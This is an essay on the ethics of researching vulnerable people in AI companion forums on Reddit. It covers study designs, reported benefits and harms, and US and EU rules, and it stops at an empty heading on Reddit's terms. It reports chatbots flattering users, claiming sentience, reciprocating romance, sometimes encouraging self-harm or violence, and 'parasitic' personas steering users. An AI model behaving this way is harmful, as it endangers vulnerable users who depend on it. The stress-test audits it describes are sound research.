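# Research ethics for studying vulnerable people in online AI companion communities

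## AI companion forums and the people who use them

An AI companion is a chatbot that a person treats as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not it was designed for that. Many users discuss their companions with one another, mostly on Reddit, a website made up of user-run forums called subreddits. Anyone can read most of these companion forums. Academics, journalists and independent investigators read them for evidence of how the chatbots affect people, and find accounts of love, illness and bereavement that users wrote for one another. Research ethics in this area concerns what these outside readers owe the people who wrote the posts.

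Companies sell some chatbots as companions. According to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), Replika has reported more than 30 million registered users and Character.AI about 3.5 million daily visitors in 2024. People also form attachments to general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *AI Companions* (Linthicum and colleagues, 2026) calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". (Linthicum and one co-author work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the others are academics from Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.) *Technically Love* (Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi, 2026) cites survey evidence that as many as 19% of US adults have used AI for romantic or sexual purposes.

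### What people post

On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a forum for people in relationships with AI, newcomers introduce their partners and members share generated portraits of themselves as a couple. They trade advice on keeping a companion's personality steady across software updates, and console each other when an update changes it. In an MIT-led study, *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) sorted the forum's top-ranked posts into six themes of fairly even size. Couple pictures made up 20% of the posts, and coping with updates and loss made up 17%.

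People use AI companion forums to discuss much more than romance. Fabes (2026), in *Me and My Bot*, used three language models to code 5,504 posts from eight companion communities. Only 45% concerned the poster's own relationship with a bot, even though Fabes had searched for phrases expressing attachment, which should have raised the share. The rest were most often about technical matters such as bugs, how-to questions and subscriptions. Among the posts about relationships, companionship and romance each accounted for a little under half, and sexual roleplay for about 8%. Forum rules and reticence may lower the figure for sexual roleplay, and the three models agreed only moderately. Chang and colleagues collected 1.38 million posts by 391,191 authors across 60 subreddits and saw a similar pattern over time. In the 3,383 posts that a deliberately strict filter identified as first-hand accounts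 of AI romance, discussion shifted between 2017 and 2025 from intimacy towards company policy, technical faults and real-world consequences.

The forums differ enormously in size. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how people experience losing a companion, counted every post on five of them up to 7 January 2026:

| Forum | All posts | Posts with text still available |
|---|---|---|
| r/CharacterAI | 651,492 | 257,203 |
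| r/Replika | 156,666 | 39,929 |
| r/Chatbots | 15,064 | 5,139 |
| r/MyBoyfriendIsAI | 6,255 | 4,755 |
| r/AIRelationships | 971 | 691 |

r/MyBoyfriendIsAI attracts a lot of press attention, but by this measure it is about a hundredth the size of r/CharacterAI. Its membership is harder to establish. The MIT-led study reported more than 27,000 members in 2025, and by early 2026 a figure of 48,000 users was circulating. It is unclear what the later figure counts, because in September 2025 Reddit replaced public member counts with figures for visitors and contributions (Tubefilter, 2025).

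### The rules of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI

The moderators describe r/MyBoyfriendIsAI as a "restricted community", which on Reddit means that anyone can read it but posting is limited. The Institute for Family Studies' *How I Found Some Empathy for the AI Boyfriend Community* reports that many posts accept comments only from vetted members, and that its writer failed the vetting. The forum is for adults, and the rules also forbid AI personas depicted as minors. Posts must be at least 95% human-written outside designated threads. Members must put warnings on sensitive material, avoid politics, and report quarrels to the moderators instead of joining them.

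The rule that outsiders remark on most is the ban on debating whether AI is sentient or conscious. Members voted for it, according to the forum's own description, and the moderators say the subject derails a forum meant for mutual support. The Justice's *Many people like Artificial Intelligence, some people love it*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, describes the ban as creating an echo chamber. Support groups commonly exclude arguments about their own premises, so the ban is less strange than it looks, but it limits what an observer can learn. Sentience talk is absent from the forum because of moderation, so its absence doesn't show what members believe.

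These rules also matter for privacy. Members have gone to some trouble to choose whom they talk with, but anyone can read the pages where they post. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026), a study of Reddit posts about turning to chatbots for comfort, accepts that such posts are public but argues that the people who wrote them still have expectations of privacy, which depend on the setting in which they wrote.

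### Vulnerability as a matter of circumstance

In research ethics, vulnerability means a raised risk of being harmed or wronged. Regulations have tended to attach it to whole categories of people, such as children and prisoners. In 2009 the bioethicist Florencia Luna proposed thinking of vulnerability as layers that circumstances can add or remove, so one person may have several and another none. This suits companion forums much better than labelling every member vulnerable, because a member's risk can change within days. Someone who is open with her family and content with her chatbot may be at no special risk, but that risk may become considerable if the company withdraws the model or a newspaper prints her post. Research methods also affect risk, since counting topics across thousands of posts exposes almost nobody, while quoting one confession can expose its author. Labelling everyone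 vulnerable also invites outsiders to speak over adults who have made a choice.

Stigma is probably the most widespread layer of vulnerability. People interviewed for *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) hid their AI relationships from friends and family so that nobody would call them delusional. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults, one participant felt ashamed after watching videos that mocked people who rely on AI for emotional support. Another lied about using AI at all because his artist friends opposed it. A participant in *Large Language Lovers* (2026) had told family members that the AI was for business. People who keep such secrets have more to lose from being quoted than people who don't, even if the words are the same.

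Isolation adds to the stakes because the forum may be one of the few places where an isolated person can talk to other people. Do and colleagues cite research in which people with smaller offline social networks were more likely to use a chatbot mainly for companionship, and in which that use was associated with lower well-being. It is not known which causes which. Some members also disclose a mental illness, often to explain why the companion helps. These disclosures are not evidence about anyone else on the forum.

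Users' ages are uncertain on all of these forums, and an adults-only rule does not verify them. Forums for particular products may have many teenage users. Chang and colleagues mention an earlier study of self-declared teenage users of r/CharacterAI. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), on teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, took its quotations from posts in 59 subreddits. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chat, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user and the legal pressure that followed. Some young people who lost access found this highly distressing.

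That episode shows a layer of vulnerability peculiar to this field, dependence on a company's product. OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back after protests, and retired it there permanently on 13 February 2026 after about two weeks' notice (OpenAI, 2026). Some users experienced this as a bereavement. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about; only a beloved pet ranked higher. Do and colleagues compiled 30 such disruptions on 19 platforms and compared the language of Reddit posts before and after. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling rose immediately. Unless a companion disappeared outright, the study included an event only if users had a documented negative reaction, so the result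 applies to changes that upset people and not to ordinary updates. Even so, the days after a model change, when researchers can gather the most evidence of attachment, are also when members are least able to cope with a stranger's attention.

### The benefits members report

Members describe benefits as readily as harms. Fabes found that 33% of posts about the poster's own bot expressed positive emotion, 18% negative emotion and 16% a mixture, while the rest contained no emotional language. Of the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed, 12.2% reported less loneliness and 6.2% reported better mental health. People interviewed for *Large Language Lovers* said that their companion had made them more sociable with humans, or had given them an emotional release that left them better able to support others. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*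 describes a man who credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt. The benefits Linthicum describes include safe spaces for exploring one's identity and low-stakes practice in social skills.

Some of this benefit comes from the forum itself rather than from a chatbot. *The AI Amplifier Effect* describes longtime members acting as informal carers, for instance by helping others manage their feelings when a companion no longer remembers them. Its researchers concluded that contact with peers eased the stigma members faced offline and kept them from sinking into their own distress.

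Cheerful posts may give too positive a picture of AI companions, because members write for one another and those who gave up on their companion unhappily have mostly stopped posting. Fabes addresses the first problem by arguing that members feigning contentment would hide their doubts, yet mixed feelings were most common, at 26%, in the posts that dealt most directly with the relationship. This does not account for the members who left. Experiments are also inconclusive. Do and colleagues cite some in which companions reduced loneliness under certain conditions, and a longer one in which heavier chatbot use was associated with more loneliness and more emotional dependence. Researchers can fairly start by assuming that a chatbot can help one member and hurt another, or do both to the same person within a year.

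### Principles, review and observation

Researchers in the United States usually reason from the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979. Congress had set up the commission after the press exposed the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The report names three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. Beneficence means doing no harm, maximizing a study's possible benefits and minimizing its possible harms. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, so that one group does not bear the risks for everyone else's benefit.

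The principles partly conflict when applied to a companion forum. Respect for persons means not treating members as patients, but it also means taking special care with a member who posts in a crisis. Researchers seldom ask themselves whether they chose the forum because the harm is concentrated there or because its posts were easy to collect, though the question matters for justice.

An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, applies such principles before a study begins. This committee, usually at a university or hospital, reads the plan, weighs risks against benefits, and examines how people will give consent or why the researchers propose to go without it. It can require changes or reject the plan. Its authority depends on whether a project meets the legal definition of human subjects research, and most journalists and independent investigators do not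 answer to any board.

Much of the research on companion forums is observational, meaning that researchers read or record what people do without intervening or contacting them. An advantage of this method is that members wrote their posts for their own reasons, not in response to an interviewer's questions. But people who do not know they are being studied cannot refuse. Huang and colleagues removed identifying details and paraphrased quotations, citing earlier research in which chatroom participants often objected to being studied without consent.

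### The harms of research, and of leaving products unexamined

Researchers who only observe a forum can still harm its members. The most obvious harm is exposure, when a relative, an employer or a hostile stranger connects a published passage with the person who wrote it. Exposure could end the marriage of someone who has told their family that the chatbot is a work tool.

Ridicule can hurt forum members even when nobody identifies them. An article in The Justice calls members "misled people" and retells details from several of their posts before concluding that they deserve compassion. A member who came across the article would recognise her own words, and might well stop reading at the first paragraph. Misdescribing the forums is less noticeable than ridicule but spreads further. A report that presents companion forums as chiefly about sex contradicts what Fabes found there, and readers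 who have never visited one, including clinicians and legislators, cannot correct it.

Research can also damage the forum itself. If members come to expect outsiders to harvest their posts, some will stop writing, and moderators may close the forum to non-members. Harassment after publicity makes both more likely. People with nowhere else to talk lose the most, since they lose both the conversation and the care of veteran members.

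Failing to study these users can also cause harm. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), researchers ran nine simulated users through 25 scenarios on Character.AI and judged 35.7% of the responses harmful. Uncritical warmth was a bigger problem than hostility. When users voiced risky intentions and the chatbot gave supportive, mirroring replies, 60.3% of those replies were judged harmful. A California judge has consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving ChatGPT users who killed themselves or attempted to, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*. The Human Line Project, a support group, has compiled roughly 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. The lawsuits are allegations and the support group's cases are not a representative sample, so neither gives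 a rate of harm, but they are reason enough to investigate. Studies with simulated users can show how a chatbot responds to a person in danger, but not what happens to that person afterwards. If nobody studies those outcomes, the company that sells the product will hold most of the evidence about them, and future users won't know the risk they are taking.

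## Choosing a way to study harm

When investigators suspect that AI companions harm some users, the method they choose to study it largely determines who bears the risk. They should start with the least intrusive design that can answer the question. If testing the chatbot alone would answer it, reading the posts of people in distress puts those people at risk and teaches the investigator nothing more. However, some of the least intrusive designs cannot answer the question.

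Researchers should choose a question before collecting data, because different questions need different evidence. Measuring how often harm occurs requires counting both the people harmed and everyone who used the chatbot. Learning how a conversation goes wrong requires seeing conversations. Showing that a chatbot made someone worse requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A companion forum supplies none of this evidence directly, since it contains only what some users chose to tell other users. Because the forum is free and open, researchers may be tempted to collect the posts first and look for a question afterwards.

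### Testing the chatbot instead of watching its users

Many questions about harm are about how a product behaves, and investigators can answer those without reading forum posts. In a simulated-user audit, a language model plays a person with a particular history and state of mind, and the investigators study how a commercial chatbot replies. The Character.AI study with nine simulated users used this method.

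In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) created 30 simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six things a user might want from a chatbot, such as reassurance or help with a risky plan. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations in total, and another model scored the replies for 13 kinds of risk that psychiatrists had chosen beforehand. Replies became more worrying as conversations went on, and did so fastest with users simulating mania or psychosis. The team also ran psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims, and the chatbots' replies to them scored significantly lower for risk. This comparison is close to an experiment because the aims stayed the same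 while the vulnerability changed, so the vulnerability is the likely reason for the higher risk scores.

The audit cannot show how often chatbots fail real people. Weilnhammer's team instructed the simulated users to provoke failures, and each conversation ended once one occurred or after ten turns. Because the audit is a stress test, its failure rate reflects the testers' persistence as much as ordinary use.

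It is also unclear how closely simulated users resemble real ones. The 27 clinicians who checked the conversations for Weilnhammer and colleagues rated their realism 4.15 out of 5 on average. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes another safety test for mental-health conversations, warns against relying on such ratings. Clinicians know how people talk in therapy, but people are usually much more direct with a chatbot, and nobody has settled what a realistic conversation should look like. A model told to act depressed may only reproduce a stereotype of depression.

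Comparisons with real people give some support to these doubts. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compared simulated conversations with about 1,000 real ones and found that the simulations missed some behaviour specific to particular subjects. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same tasks. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback, and more capable models did not necessarily imitate people better. Both studies concerned practical tasks, and imitating someone who is in love or in crisis is unlikely to be easier.

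Results can also depend on how researchers access the chatbot. Most automated tests use an API, a connection for software developers, while the public uses an app or website. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, some through the API and some on the website, where research assistants pasted each message by hand. The simulated user opened with a conspiracy theory, a delusional or manic idea, or pseudoscience. ChatGPT-4o scored nearly twice as high for harmful behaviour through the API as on the website, and suggested outside help 40 times as often on the website as through the API. For ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction. On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5.

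Audit results also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour when tested through the API on SpiralBench. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in October, the ratio had reversed, although the model's name had not changed. Investigators should therefore audit the version that the public uses and record the date of every conversation.

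Twenty turns is short for a companion relationship. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined four weeks of repeated interaction with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika. Over that time, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions and increasingly set boundaries or referred them elsewhere, a change that a single-session test would have missed.

### Records and memories that people volunteer

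In one of Kirgis and colleagues' simulated conversations, the user agreed to call a crisis line, then kept typing from the ambulance and the hospital, and ChatGPT-5 responded as if nothing were odd. To learn what happens to people outside the chat, researchers need real participants, and the least intrusive way to involve them is to let them come forward.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the conversations of users who report that a chatbot harmed them psychologically. Users or their relatives supplied the records, some through a survey approved by a university ethics board and others through the Human Line Project, which removed identifying details first. The set covered 19 people, 4,761 conversations and 391,562 messages. The team defined 28 behaviours to look for and had a language model label the messages.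 Two researchers checked every message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent.

The records let researchers trace how harm develops, message by message. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and more than 70% of their messages contained sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement). After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to suggest that it was sentient. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged them or pointed to help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. When users voiced violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged or assisted violence in 17% of cases according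 to one passage of the paper, but in 33.3% according to another passage and Moore and colleagues' online summary.

The study by Moore and colleagues doesn't show how often chatbot conversations end badly, because it included only people who had come to harm and left out records without signs of delusion. The lack of records from contented users for comparison is a more serious problem than the small number of participants. One of the most common behaviours the researchers counted as sycophantic was summarising what the user had just said. Chatbots do this in all sorts of conversations, so it may be no more frequent in those that end badly. The researchers claim only correlations, and the link between romance and long conversations could have more than one explanation. A romantic reply might keep someone talking, or someone settling in for a long conversation might be more inclined to romance.

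Interviews can cover what happened away from the screen, which a chat log may not record. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many had started with practical or creative work and drifted into emotional support, role-play or grand theories. Some then acted on what they and the chatbot had produced, by publicising it or pursuing a patent, and some lost sleep or money or damaged their relationships.

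Interviews rely on hindsight. People who volunteer to talk about a delusional spiral have already concluded that it was one, so interviews will miss those who still believe what the chatbot told them and those who had intense conversations but came to no harm. Participants may also remember events in a neater order than they happened. Investigators can check one kind of evidence against another. Moore and colleagues interviewed many of the people whose chat logs they held, and the accounts agreed with the logs. Journalists had already independently confirmed the events for some participants.

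Waiting for volunteers is slow. The survey that Moore and colleagues used was open from September 2025 to January 2026, and 19 usable sets of records is a small return for that much effort. The material is far richer than anything on a forum, however, and the people who supplied it knew what it was for. (One of the 19 had died by suicide.)

### Estimating how common harm is

Audits and studies of volunteers cannot show how common harm is, and a forum with thousands of posts looks more promising. Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied what members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI discuss and how they describe the effects of AI companions on their lives. They used Reddit's official API to collect the 1,506 top-ranked posts from December 2024 to August 2025. They regarded the posts as public and did not contact the members. Software produced the six themes by grouping posts with similar meanings. A language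 model then applied 19 classifiers, each sorting posts by one feature, such as how the relationship began or which harms the post mentions.

The best-known result is that 25.4% of posts described a clear net benefit from the AI relationship and 3.0% a clear net harm. Those are percentages of all 1,506 posts, but only 30.7% of the posts, about 460, gave enough information to judge the overall effect. Among those, roughly 83% described a benefit, 10% described a harm, and the rest described mixed experiences. Both harm figures are correct, but they leave very different impressions. None of these figures is a percentage of users, because one member can write many posts.

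It is also easy to assume that whatever a post leaves out is absent from the user's life. According to the study's overview, 72.1% of users were single, but that category includes posts that did not mention a partner. Similarly, 71.0% of posts mentioned no harm, but this doesn't show that those users experienced none, since someone sharing a picture of herself with her companion has no reason to list the drawbacks.

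Collecting the top-ranked posts adds another bias. Members' votes help determine the ranking, so a post expressing regret needs votes from people who are mostly happy with their companions. Pataranutaporn and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that the sample misses people who left and that the forum openly favors positive stories. The 3.0% figure is probably too low even for everyone who has ever posted there, and it can't be generalized to all companion users.

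The study is more useful for learning what members describe than for estimating how many are harmed. Signs of emotional dependence appeared in 9.5% of posts, about three times as many as described a net harm, so members often mention a problem without concluding that the relationship is bad for them. More posts described falling into a relationship unintentionally (10.2%) than seeking one out (6.5%). Yang and colleagues' interviewees also often described starting with practical use and drifting into a relationship, and agreement between two different methods is better evidence of this pattern than either percentage.

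A reliable estimate of how often harm occurs would require following a random sample of users, whether or not they post anywhere. The companies are best placed to produce one because they hold all users' conversations. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised reports of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers. OpenAI has published estimates of how many users show signs of a mental-health crisis, but outsiders cannot check them.

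### Finding a pattern nobody has described

Investigators can count harms usefully only when they know what to count. Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, began with news reports of chatbot-induced psychosis and the question of what the chatbots were doing with these users. Lopez worked alone and without AI help, reading "hundreds if not thousands" of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and spent almost a month on this and some planned follow-up essays.

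From about April 2025, a pattern distinct from psychosis appeared among people who mostly used ChatGPT-4o. They began to announce that a personality inside the chatbot had awakened, and their accounts then filled with AI-written text about consciousness, recursion and spirals. Many then started a project with the chatbot, such as a manifesto, a campaign for AI rights or a set of prompts meant to bring out similar personalities in other people's chatbots. Lopez called the relationship parasitic where it harmed the user, but stressed that psychosis was the exception and that some cases looked harmless.

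A classifier applied to single posts would probably have missed this pattern, which shows up only when someone follows an account over several months. Reading that much of an account is also very intrusive, because it reveals what the owner cared about before the chatbot, and perhaps an illness or a drug habit as well. Lopez drew on such details to suggest that the people most likely to be affected used psychedelics or a lot of cannabis, had a mental illness, a brain injury or a neurodivergent condition, or were interested in mysticism. Without a comparison group of other frequent ChatGPT users, nobody can tell whether these traits were unusually common.

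In the comments, readers questioned the evidence, and Lopez reported having recorded 115 cases, some of which involved no delusion. Lopez guessed, with little confidence, that there were 2,000 to 10,000 cases in total. ChatGPT had around 800 million users at the time, so even 10,000 cases would be about one in 80,000 users. One reader objected that most people never post online, so the true number could exceed a million. The recorded cases are not enough to tell which estimate is closer.

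Another reader challenged the claim that most cases were clearly parasitic, and Lopez agreed that it was overstated and edited the essay. Others wanted an anonymised table of the cases, or asked whether anyone had interviewed the people involved. The essay describes at length what the personalities wrote but has little on what their users believed or felt. A few readers described their own experiences in the comments, which suggests that an open invitation would have found willing participants.

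Lopez told readers that the essay avoided discussing individuals' delusions so as not to draw hostile attention to them or psychoanalyse strangers. But the essay includes screenshots of users' writing, and a footnote says that Lopez has one person's real name and location, in case somebody wants to follow up. In the comments, someone asked readers to stop gossiping about the people used as examples. An ethics board would probably have asked why Lopez needed the name.

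In one part of the investigation, Lopez pasted a few of the circulating prompts into ChatGPT-5, which exposed nobody further. A similar personality appeared about half the time. A larger version of this test, with ordinary prompts for comparison, could show whether the text itself sets off the behaviour. Researchers doing an exploratory reading of a forum can reasonably stop once the pattern is clear enough to test on a chatbot, instead of adding more people to the study.

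### Showing that a chatbot caused harm

Timing offers some evidence of cause. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April, shortly after OpenAI updated ChatGPT-4o on 27 March. A company's update reaches users regardless of their condition, so it is reasonable to compare the periods before and after it. Do and colleagues used this design to study the loss of companions. But the surge Lopez found was in posts that fitted a pattern, and such posts can also become more common when a vocabulary spreads between forums.

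A randomised trial would give a clearer answer but raises an ethical problem. One of Lopez's readers considered giving the prompts to volunteers, but realised that a proper warning would probably deter or protect susceptible people. Running the trial without the warning would be indefensible. Evidence that chatbots cause severe harm will therefore have to come from several weaker designs whose results agree, ideally including studies that follow users from before any problems start.

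| Design | Who is exposed | Frequency | Mechanism | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | No forum member | No, since testers choose the users | How a chatbot responds, turn by turn | Yes for the chatbot's replies, no for effects on people |
| Volunteered chat records | People who chose to take part, and anyone they mention | No, since participants joined because of harm | Real exchanges in detail | Correlations only |
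| Interviews | People who chose to take part | No | How events unfolded offline and what they meant to the person | Only the person's own explanation |
| Classifying forum posts | Members who do not know about the study, especially if it quotes them | Share of the posts collected, not of users | Hints for later study | No |
| Following forum accounts | Members who do not know about the study, in much more detail | A minimum number of cases | A possible sequence of events | Clues from timing |

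### Working without an ethics board

Some independent investigators can work under another institution's ethics board. Moore and colleagues included two independent researchers in a project that a university board had approved. One of them, Samuel Paech, created SpiralBench and also worked with the Princeton researchers on Kirgis and colleagues' audit. Someone who has built a useful tool or found a new pattern can bring it to a university team, which can offer an ethics review in return.

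An investigator who stays independent should at least write a protocol before reading any accounts. It should state the question and explain why a less intrusive design will not answer it. It should also define a case, set a point at which to stop collecting, and list the details the investigator will not record, beginning with names and locations. It should set out what to do if a post suggests that its writer is about to attempt suicide, because that decision is hard to make well under pressure. Depositing a dated copy with a public registry such as the Open Science Framework lets readers see later what changed. If Lopez had written down a definition of a case, readers could have told how many of the 115 cases involved harm, and the claim about most of them might not have needed correcting.

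Outside reviewers are most useful before data collection starts. Lopez thanked three people for feedback on the essay, but the objections that changed it came from strangers after the screenshots and the footnote were already public. At least one reviewer should doubt the investigator's theory. Another should, if possible, have an AI companion, since that person can notice condescending descriptions or revealing details that others miss. Reviewers should see the protocol and then the draft, and know that the investigator will withhold anything they consider unsafe for the people it describes.

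A clinician can advise on what the evidence allows an investigator to claim. A psychiatrist on Moore and colleagues' team helped define the behaviours the team looked for. An independent investigator might use a few hours of a clinician's time to work on the case definition and emergency plan and to read the draft. One clinician's judgement isn't definitive, though. Clinicians working with Weilnhammer and colleagues agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41) when they rated how worrying the same chatbot replies were.

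Unlike an ethics board, these reviewers cannot stop a project. The investigator chooses them, may choose friends, and may ignore their advice. Publishing the protocol and naming the reviewers, with their permission, makes these problems harder to hide. If a reviewer objected to the method and the investigator went ahead anyway, the published work should include the objection.

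## Deciding which rules and reviews apply

Researchers who work without an ethics board still have to find out which rules apply to them. US rules on human subjects research mainly apply to institutions, but European data protection law and Reddit's terms can apply to anyone who collects posts. The same post can fall outside the US rules and still count as sensitive personal data in Europe.

### The US Common Rule

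The main US regulation on research with people is the Common Rule (45 CFR part 46). According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), it governs research that federal agencies support. Researchers have had to comply with the current version since January 2019. Many universities apply the same standards to research without federal money, so an unfunded study of Reddit may still go to an ethics board.

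An investigator first needs to know whether the project legally counts as research. *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (US Department of Health and Human Services, 2020) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The definition excludes journalism, biography and similar work that focuses directly on the people it describes. Counting how many forum members report distress is therefore research under the rule but a magazine profile of one member is not, even though the profile is far more likely to expose someone. Public health surveillance, such as tracking injuries from consumer products, is also excluded, but only when a public health authority conducts or authorises it, so a volunteer group that collects cases of chatbot harm does not qualify for this exclusion just because its work is similar.

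Research involves a human subject if the investigator learns about a living person through intervention or interaction, or obtains or uses identifiable private information about them. Interaction includes any communication, so even a single message asking a member what she meant by a post would bring a project under this definition. Intervention includes manipulating someone's surroundings. Covertly posting AI-written comments to see how people react, as University of Zurich researchers did on a Reddit debating forum, would count. The posts of a member who has died fall outside the definition, even if relatives would recognise them.

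If the investigator only reads posts, the project involves human subjects only when the posts are private and identifiable. Information is private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording them. It is also private if they gave it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to become public, as with a medical record.

This definition is hard to apply to a forum, and the regulations do not specifically mention internet research, as the federal office that oversees them noted in a webinar (OHRP, 2014). In March 2013, a committee that advises HHS approved some of the most detailed federal advice on the subject. The advice is not legally binding and predates the current version of the rule. The committee advised treating anything people deliberately post online as public, unless the law or the site's own policies indicate otherwise. It noted that users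 may wrongly assume a post is private, and that this assumption is not always reasonable. But it wanted researchers to consider the norms and requests a community has expressed, even if they are not binding. It compared some forums to Alcoholics Anonymous meetings, whose members expect confidentiality inside and outside the room.

This advice could support treating posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI as either public or private. Anyone can read the forum, so posting there is public behaviour under the committee's test of access. The committee also described a cruder test, under which a venue is private if people need authorisation to take part, and r/MyBoyfriendIsAI restricts who can post. Sites that exist to present comments to the public, such as newspaper comment sections, are an exception, but a support forum is not obviously one of them. Most ethics boards would probably apply the access test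 and call the posts public.

Information is identifiable if the investigator can readily find out whose it is, or if a person's identity is associated with it. Neither the regulations nor official guidance defined "readily", and the committee doubted that counting the clicks needed to reach a name would help. Boards have to judge when details that are harmless separately would identify someone if combined. Federal agencies must re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, with advice from experts in re-identification. The Congressional Research Service reports that some commentators think the definition is too weak because AI is making it easier to identify people from supposedly anonymous information.

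Even if posts count as identifiable private information, the project may be exempt. One exemption, reproduced in the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)*, covers secondary research, which reuses existing information. It applies whenever the information is publicly available, however sensitive. Information that is not publicly available can also qualify if the investigator keeps no record that would readily identify anyone, does not contact the subjects and will not re-identify them.

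A separate exemption, for observing public behaviour, depends partly on how sensitive the records are. When the HHS committee wrote, a project lost this exemption if its records identified people and disclosure could damage their reputation, finances or employability. The current version has similar conditions, but also lets a board exempt identifiable records after a limited review. Disclosure could cause this kind of damage to someone who has told their family that the chatbot is a work tool. The choice of exemption can therefore determine whether anyone reviews the risk of exposure, so researchers should describe that risk to the board whichever exemption they claim.

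UNC-Chapel Hill's *Office of Human Research Ethics SOP 3201* warns that online researchers may include protected groups without knowing it. Children are one such group, and the exemption for observing public behaviour covers them only if the researchers take no part in what they observe.

If no exemption applies, the board reviews the project and normally requires informed consent. It can waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver will not harm people's rights or welfare, and the research would not be practicable without the waiver. Minimal risk means no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily face in daily life or in routine examinations.

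A project that a board decides is "not human subjects research" may still be harmful, because the board has only found that it has no authority over the project. Some universities encourage more care than the law requires. Oklahoma State University's *Informed Consent for Internet Research* asks researchers to consider how sensitive the topic is and how private the setting seems to the people in it. UMBC's *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information* tells researchers to contact the university before merging public data sets if doing so could make people easier to identify.

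### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to researchers established in the European Union, wherever the people they study live. It can also apply to researchers outside the EU who monitor the behaviour of people in it. Following the account of a forum member in the EU for months looks like monitoring, while counting topics across a forum is less clearly so. Purely personal activity is exempt, but this does not cover publishing findings, so an independent investigator who publishes cannot rely on the exemption. The UK has kept a very similar law.

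Posts with usernames attached are almost always personal data under the GDPR, which covers any information about an identifiable person and lists online identifiers among the things that can identify someone. The US definition depends mainly on what the investigator can readily find out, whereas the European test also includes methods that other people are reasonably likely to use. Posts can therefore remain personal data after usernames are replaced with codes, if a search for the text leads back to the account. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not be personal data for a recipient who has no realistic way of identifying anyone. That ruling helps a colleague who receives a table of coded results more than someone who holds the full text of public posts.

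Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about a person's health, sex life or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Companion forums contain all three, and the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that Article 9 also covers information that reveals such facts indirectly. For example, a woman who introduces her AI girlfriend may reveal her orientation without stating it. A classifier that marks a member's posts for signs of depression may also create health data that the member never disclosed.

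One exception covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". Someone who posts on a forum knowing that anyone can read it has arguably done this. But in a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice looked for a deliberate choice to make the information accessible to the general public. A researcher might have trouble showing that a member made this choice if the member thought of the forum as restricted because newcomers needed approval. The exception also covers only what people publish about themselves, so it would not cover what a member writes about her husband's drinking.

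Another exception, for scientific research, depends on EU or national law and requires safeguards, such as collecting no more data than the study needs. National laws differ, so teams in Finland and Italy studying the same posts could face different requirements. A university's data protection officer can usually explain the local rules. An independent investigator may have to pay for legal advice and may find it harder to show that the work counts as scientific research.

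Neither exception removes the GDPR's other requirements. Researchers still need a general legal basis for using the data, often a public-interest task for universities and "legitimate interests" for others. They must keep the data secure and respond to objections. They must also notify the people whose data they use, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, in which case a public notice can replace individual messages. EU countries make separate allowances for journalism and academic expression, and these also vary by country.

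### Reddit's terms

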